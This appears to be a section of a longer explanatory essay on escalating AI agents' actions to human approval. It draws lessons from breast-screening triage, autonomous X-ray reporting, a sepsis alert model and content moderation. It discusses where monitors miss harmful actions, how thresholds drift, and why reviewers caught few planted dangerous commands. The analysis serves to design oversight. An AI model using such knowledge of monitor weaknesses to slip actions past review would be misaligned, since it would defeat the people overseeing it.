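A rule that requires human approval also depends on someone being available to respond. At Nuro, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. If it had needed approval for an irreversible action at 11 p.m., it might have waited until morning. A rule that blocks such actions would let the agent continue with the rest of the task, but the engineer would have to carry out any necessary ones by hand.

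## What older triage systems show: medicine and content moderation

Hospitals and social media platforms have for years used scores to decide which cases a person should review. Breast screening is especially informative because cancers that radiologists miss are usually diagnosed later, often within a couple of years.

### One reader or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which an AI score determined whether a mammogram needed a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance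 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images.

At least one person therefore still read every mammogram. The equivalent for an agent would be one person approving every action and a second checking the riskiest ones. The trial can't show what happens when nobody looks at a case.

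| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates in the first row. It also reports that reading workload fell by 44% in interim results. That works out at about 1.12 readings per examination instead of two, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

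Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 12% fewer (about 82 compared with 93), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. The percentage is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional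 cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Approval gates have a similar problem, since a reviewer who refuses more actions looks more effective if the deployer counts every refusal as harm prevented.

The trial also tested several changes at once. Radiologists in the AI group had marks on the image to guide them, so the results don't show how much the triage rule contributed.

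Fewer than 1% of the women had a known cancer, which is close to the 0.5% rate of harmful actions in the running example. Without AI, two radiologists caught 73.8% of these cancers, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make reviewers ineffective. Radiologists train for years to find one kind of danger, and they don't have a different task to finish while they look for it.

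A software update can change such a policy even if nobody edits the rule. Norwegian researchers compared version 1.7 of the software used in the MASAI trial with version 2.1 on past examinations. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. A clinic with the same two-reader rule would therefore send more of these cancers to a second reader after the update. This update helped, but a deployer who keeps the same threshold can't assume that the next update will too.

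### Images that nobody reads

Having no radiologist read low-scoring examinations saves more work. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores for 13,896 past mammography examinations. Scores of 1 to 5 went to 58% of the examinations without cancer and to 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening (1.6%). At the detection rate of MASAI's control group, leaving those examinations unread would miss about one additional cancer for every 13,000 women. Another 74 of the 305 interval cancers had the same scores, but radiologists had already missed those.

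Some clinics let software report chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes these reports without a radiologist and received European certification in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. An approval gate that lets an AI agent's low-risk actions run works the same way.

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems. The table uses their counts for six studies, and they reconstructed most of these counts from published accuracy figures.

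| Study location | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared without a reader | Abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal share of cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 7.7% |
| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 5.0% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 11% | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 0.7% |
| UAE, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.08% |
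| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 0.10% |
| Moscow, preventive checks | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 0.09% |

The last column shows the selective risk, which is almost the same in the three largest studies. Yet the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, and the Moscow system missed about one in 900. Disease was so rare in the Indian study that a system could clear nearly everything and still be right 99.9% of the time.

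The Indian system would have passed the conformal rule with a budget of 0.1%, because its 1,012 misses (1,011 plus the extra 1) divided by 1,012,852 is just under 0.1%. The bound is valid for the rate of missed disease among all patients, but few doctors would accept a test that misses a third of abnormal images.

Doctors normally judge a test by the share of sick patients it catches. A deployer can judge an agent's escalation policy the same way by calibrating on harmful actions alone, as Rahman and colleagues suggest for fields under attack. With the standard conformal rule, a 5% limit on the share of harmful actions missed requires at least 19 known harmful actions. At the running example's harm rate, finding 19 would take about 3,800 labelled actions. The limit would hold however rare harm became, as long as the harmful actions stayed similar.

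The evidence for these systems is weaker than Vasilev and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the systems are ready for clinical use. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. They rated the Danish, Singaporean, UAE and Indian studies as having a high risk of bias, and their own Moscow study as having a low risk. The Moscow figures are odd because they imply that none of the 260,058 flagged images was a false alarm and that 45% of preventive X-rays were abnormal. The review puts the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays between 1% and 20%.

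The share of work saved also depends on how many patients have normal X-rays. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a study of Dutch hospitals, AI could identify half of the normal X-rays, but this would reduce the reporting workload by only 15% because 29% of the images were normal. The review lists 53% for that study. It also lists 28% for the Danish one, although its own counts give 8.5%.

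Clinics have adopted the technology gradually. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas, which takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups so healthy people can go home quickly. Oxipit announced a Norwegian pilot in June 2025. Such a clinic would have to pay radiologists to read a sample of the images the software had cleared to measure its miss rate in live use. Similarly, a company deploying AI agents would have to audit actions that no human had reviewed.

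### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) uses learning to defer in medical imaging and leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

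CoDoC learns from past cases for which three things are known: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. Suppose the AI's score is $z$ and it classifies a patient as healthy. Deferring to the clinician helps if the patient is ill and the clinician notices, and does damage if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. If $w$ is the weight given to catching disease and $1-w$ the weight given to avoiding false alarms, the best rule is to defer when

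$$w\, f(z, \text{clinician says ill} \mid \text{ill}) > (1-w)\, f(z, \text{clinician says ill} \mid \text{healthy})$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of that combination of score and opinion among ill or healthy patients. A mirror-image rule applies when the AI classifies the patient as ill. Because records contain few ill patients, CoDoC smooths these frequencies before comparing them. A simple search for the best thresholds did about as well on large datasets but worse on a small one, where many thresholds fitted the past cases equally well.

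The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer.

| Method | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

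Deferring to two readers cut the reading workload by two-thirds and false alarms by about a fifth (25% according to the paper's summary). Most images would have had no human reader, unlike in MASAI.

Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the one-reader version as more accurate than standard double reading. It raised fewer false alarms but detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test counts a detection rate as no worse if it is up to five percentage points lower, which would allow about 21 more missed cancers. A deployer should check the size of such a margin before accepting a claim that a gate is "as safe as" human review.

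In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two best ones. Training the deferral rule on the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, made almost no difference for those two because the radiologists had too little to add where the systems were unsure.

The same check would be useful for agents. Anthropic's testers would have stopped only six dangerous commands that its classifier missed, out of 1,053. Before building an escalation rule based on the classifier's score, a deployer with similar data could work out the most that any such rule could gain from those reviewers.

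One diagnostic AI did worse on American patients than on British ones, but CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists after the researchers retrained the deferral rule on local cases. This result supports recalibrating locally, but it doesn't show that an old threshold can be reused.

All these results come from replaying past decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". Clinicians might read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only those where the AI's prediction was uncertain.

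### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and many used it to trigger alerts.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time, so hospital staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

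A conformal threshold could have limited missed sepsis cases, but only by flagging too many patients to be useful. If the scores followed the bell curves assumed earlier for agents, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 would have to flag about two-thirds of all patients to catch 80% of cases.

The model's training labels contributed to this failure, so distribution shift does not fully explain it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. A risk score for agents would have the same fault if developers trained it only on actions that users had refused, because it would learn to predict which dangers users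 notice.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a clearer example of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at a fixed threshold before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker than usual, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But staff still had to deal with them during a crisis.

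### What changed afterwards

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems. The table shows the score threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

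| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for catching 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four sites had trained the model locally, yet their thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients. Companies that use the same agent product could face the same problem, since a threshold that suits one company's payments may not suit another's.

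The 60% figure also excludes some of the hardest patients. The developer advises against using first-hour scores when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the alerts would have come in time for only about 42% of cases.

The detection rate also depends on whether it is counted per patient or per score. At Michigan, 60% of patients with sepsis had at least one score above the threshold before onset, but only 25% of the individual scores from the four hours before onset were above it. If a gate has to stop one particular action, a high score for another action in the same run is not enough.

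By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new, better version of the model, but more than 100 were still using the old one.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, without showing its scores to clinicians. Of 198,494 visits, 2.9% involved sepsis under one common definition and 1.2% under another. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.89 under the first definition and 0.94 under the second.

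The scores were also not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. But the model's performance did not decline during the test, which began about nine and a half months after the training data ended and lasted nearly six months. Shift therefore does not happen at a constant rate, so a deployer who recalibrates on a fixed schedule may do it too often in stable periods and too late after a sudden change.

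*Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models for patients recovering from surgery, describes one model that improved after local adaptation and another that stayed fairly stable without it, so hospitals need to find out whether their own model needs adapting. In 2024, 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI monitored at least some of their models after deployment. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) lists ordinary events that can make a model fail, including new treatment guidelines and a change of laboratory equipment. An agent's deployer would similarly need to know when another team changes a tool or an access rule.

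### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

A good alarm can make its own record look worse. If a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the patient later counts as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how to correct for this. Let $A$ be an alert, $D$ the bad outcome that staff later observe, and $CE$ the change in the overall rate of that outcome caused by using the model. The true share of correct alerts is

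$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger alerts, and 20 of those 100 would become seriously ill without treatment. Treatment prevents illness in 10 of the 20, so the alerts appear to be 10% correct. The model reduced the overall rate of illness by one percentage point, so $CE$ is −0.01. Dividing this by the alert rate of 0.1 and subtracting the result adds back the missing 10 points, giving the true figure of 20%.

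In simulations, the apparent share of correct alerts fell about 65% below the true value when the model made treatment 16 percentage points more likely. A hospital that trusted the apparent figure might abandon a useful model because successful treatment made its correct alerts look wrong. Correcting the figure requires a reliable estimate of how much the treatment helps, which is hard to get from ordinary records.

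Part of this problem is easier with agents, because someone can still inspect a refused command or run it in an isolated copy of the system to find out what it would have done. Nobody can check what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Ansari and colleagues also show that results for patients without an alert stay unbiased if the model affects treatment only through its alerts. For a gate, this means that refusals don't distort the harm rate among actions that ran without review, as long as someone detects the harm.

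### Content moderation

Social media platforms handle far more cases than hospitals, and many come from people trying to get past the filter. Platforms commonly use two score thresholds. Software removes posts with very high scores, sends uncertain ones to a moderator and leaves the rest up. Moderators also review posts that users report, whatever their score. An agent's gate has the same three options if it can block an action, send it to a person for approval or let it run.

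The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe how they use automated moderation, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms must report twice a year. A platform may not settle a complaint by automated means alone, so every appeal should involve a qualified person.

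The Act doesn't define a formula for the error rate, and the share of decisions reversed on appeal is a poor substitute. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and moderators restore 1,600 posts. The platform could report that it reversed 40% of appealed decisions or 1.6% of all removals. Neither figure is the error rate, because many people don't appeal. If moderators checked 1,000 removed posts at random and found 50 wrong removals, the estimated error rate would be 5%, about three times the 1.6% figure.

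Appeals against removals also don't reveal harmful posts that the software left up. The Act lets people complain if the platform keeps a post they reported, but someone has to notice the post first. An agent's users would likewise complain about blocked payments but not about harm they hadn't noticed, so a deployer who adjusted the threshold only in response to complaints would make it steadily more lenient.

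Moderators often disagree about whether a post breaks the rules, especially when it contains sarcasm or a quotation. A platform can also change its rules, which makes some of its past labels wrong. People who want to evade the filter learn from each removal and try a new spelling or an altered image, so a calibration set of past posts represents attempts that no longer work.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

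| | Breast screening | Content moderation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of case | One kind of image | New topics and formats all the time | New tools and tasks |
| How errors come to light | Later diagnosis, usually within two years | Appeals, user reports and audits | Complaints, audits or not at all |
| Who reviews | Trained radiologists | Trained moderators | Often the user who wants the task done |
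| Deliberate evasion | None | Constant | Possible wherever the agent reads outside text |

Escalating actions by agents that process similar invoices all day is most like triage in breast screening, especially if an accountant later checks the books. It is more like content moderation when the agents browse the web or read email from strangers.

None of these systems relied on a conformal guarantee. MASAI used a fixed cut-off on a vendor's score. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate when a clinician is likely to do better. For the second sepsis model, the researchers calculated comparison thresholds by measuring how many cases each would catch. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy but does not require a proven limit on harm.

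A conformal guarantee would not have prevented the main failures either. The first sepsis model had poor labels and ranked patients badly. During the pandemic, the patients changed within weeks, so a threshold calibrated in January 2020 would have lost its guarantee by April. A guarantee that limited the share of sick patients missed would have been more useful for the autonomous X-ray systems, whose developers had large sets of records and a fairly stable task.

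MASAI's method may be easier to transfer than its threshold. The trial measured the results of the whole workflow, including the radiologists' mistakes, so it didn't need to assume a catch rate. A deployer could randomly assign runs to two escalation policies and compare the total harm after review. If each policy handled 5,000 of the running example's daily actions, and one policy halved a harm rate of 0.1%, the deployer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after about ten days. Detecting a 12% reduction, the size of the difference in interval cancers in MASAI, would take about 200 days. These figures assume that harmful actions occur independently and that someone identifies all of them.
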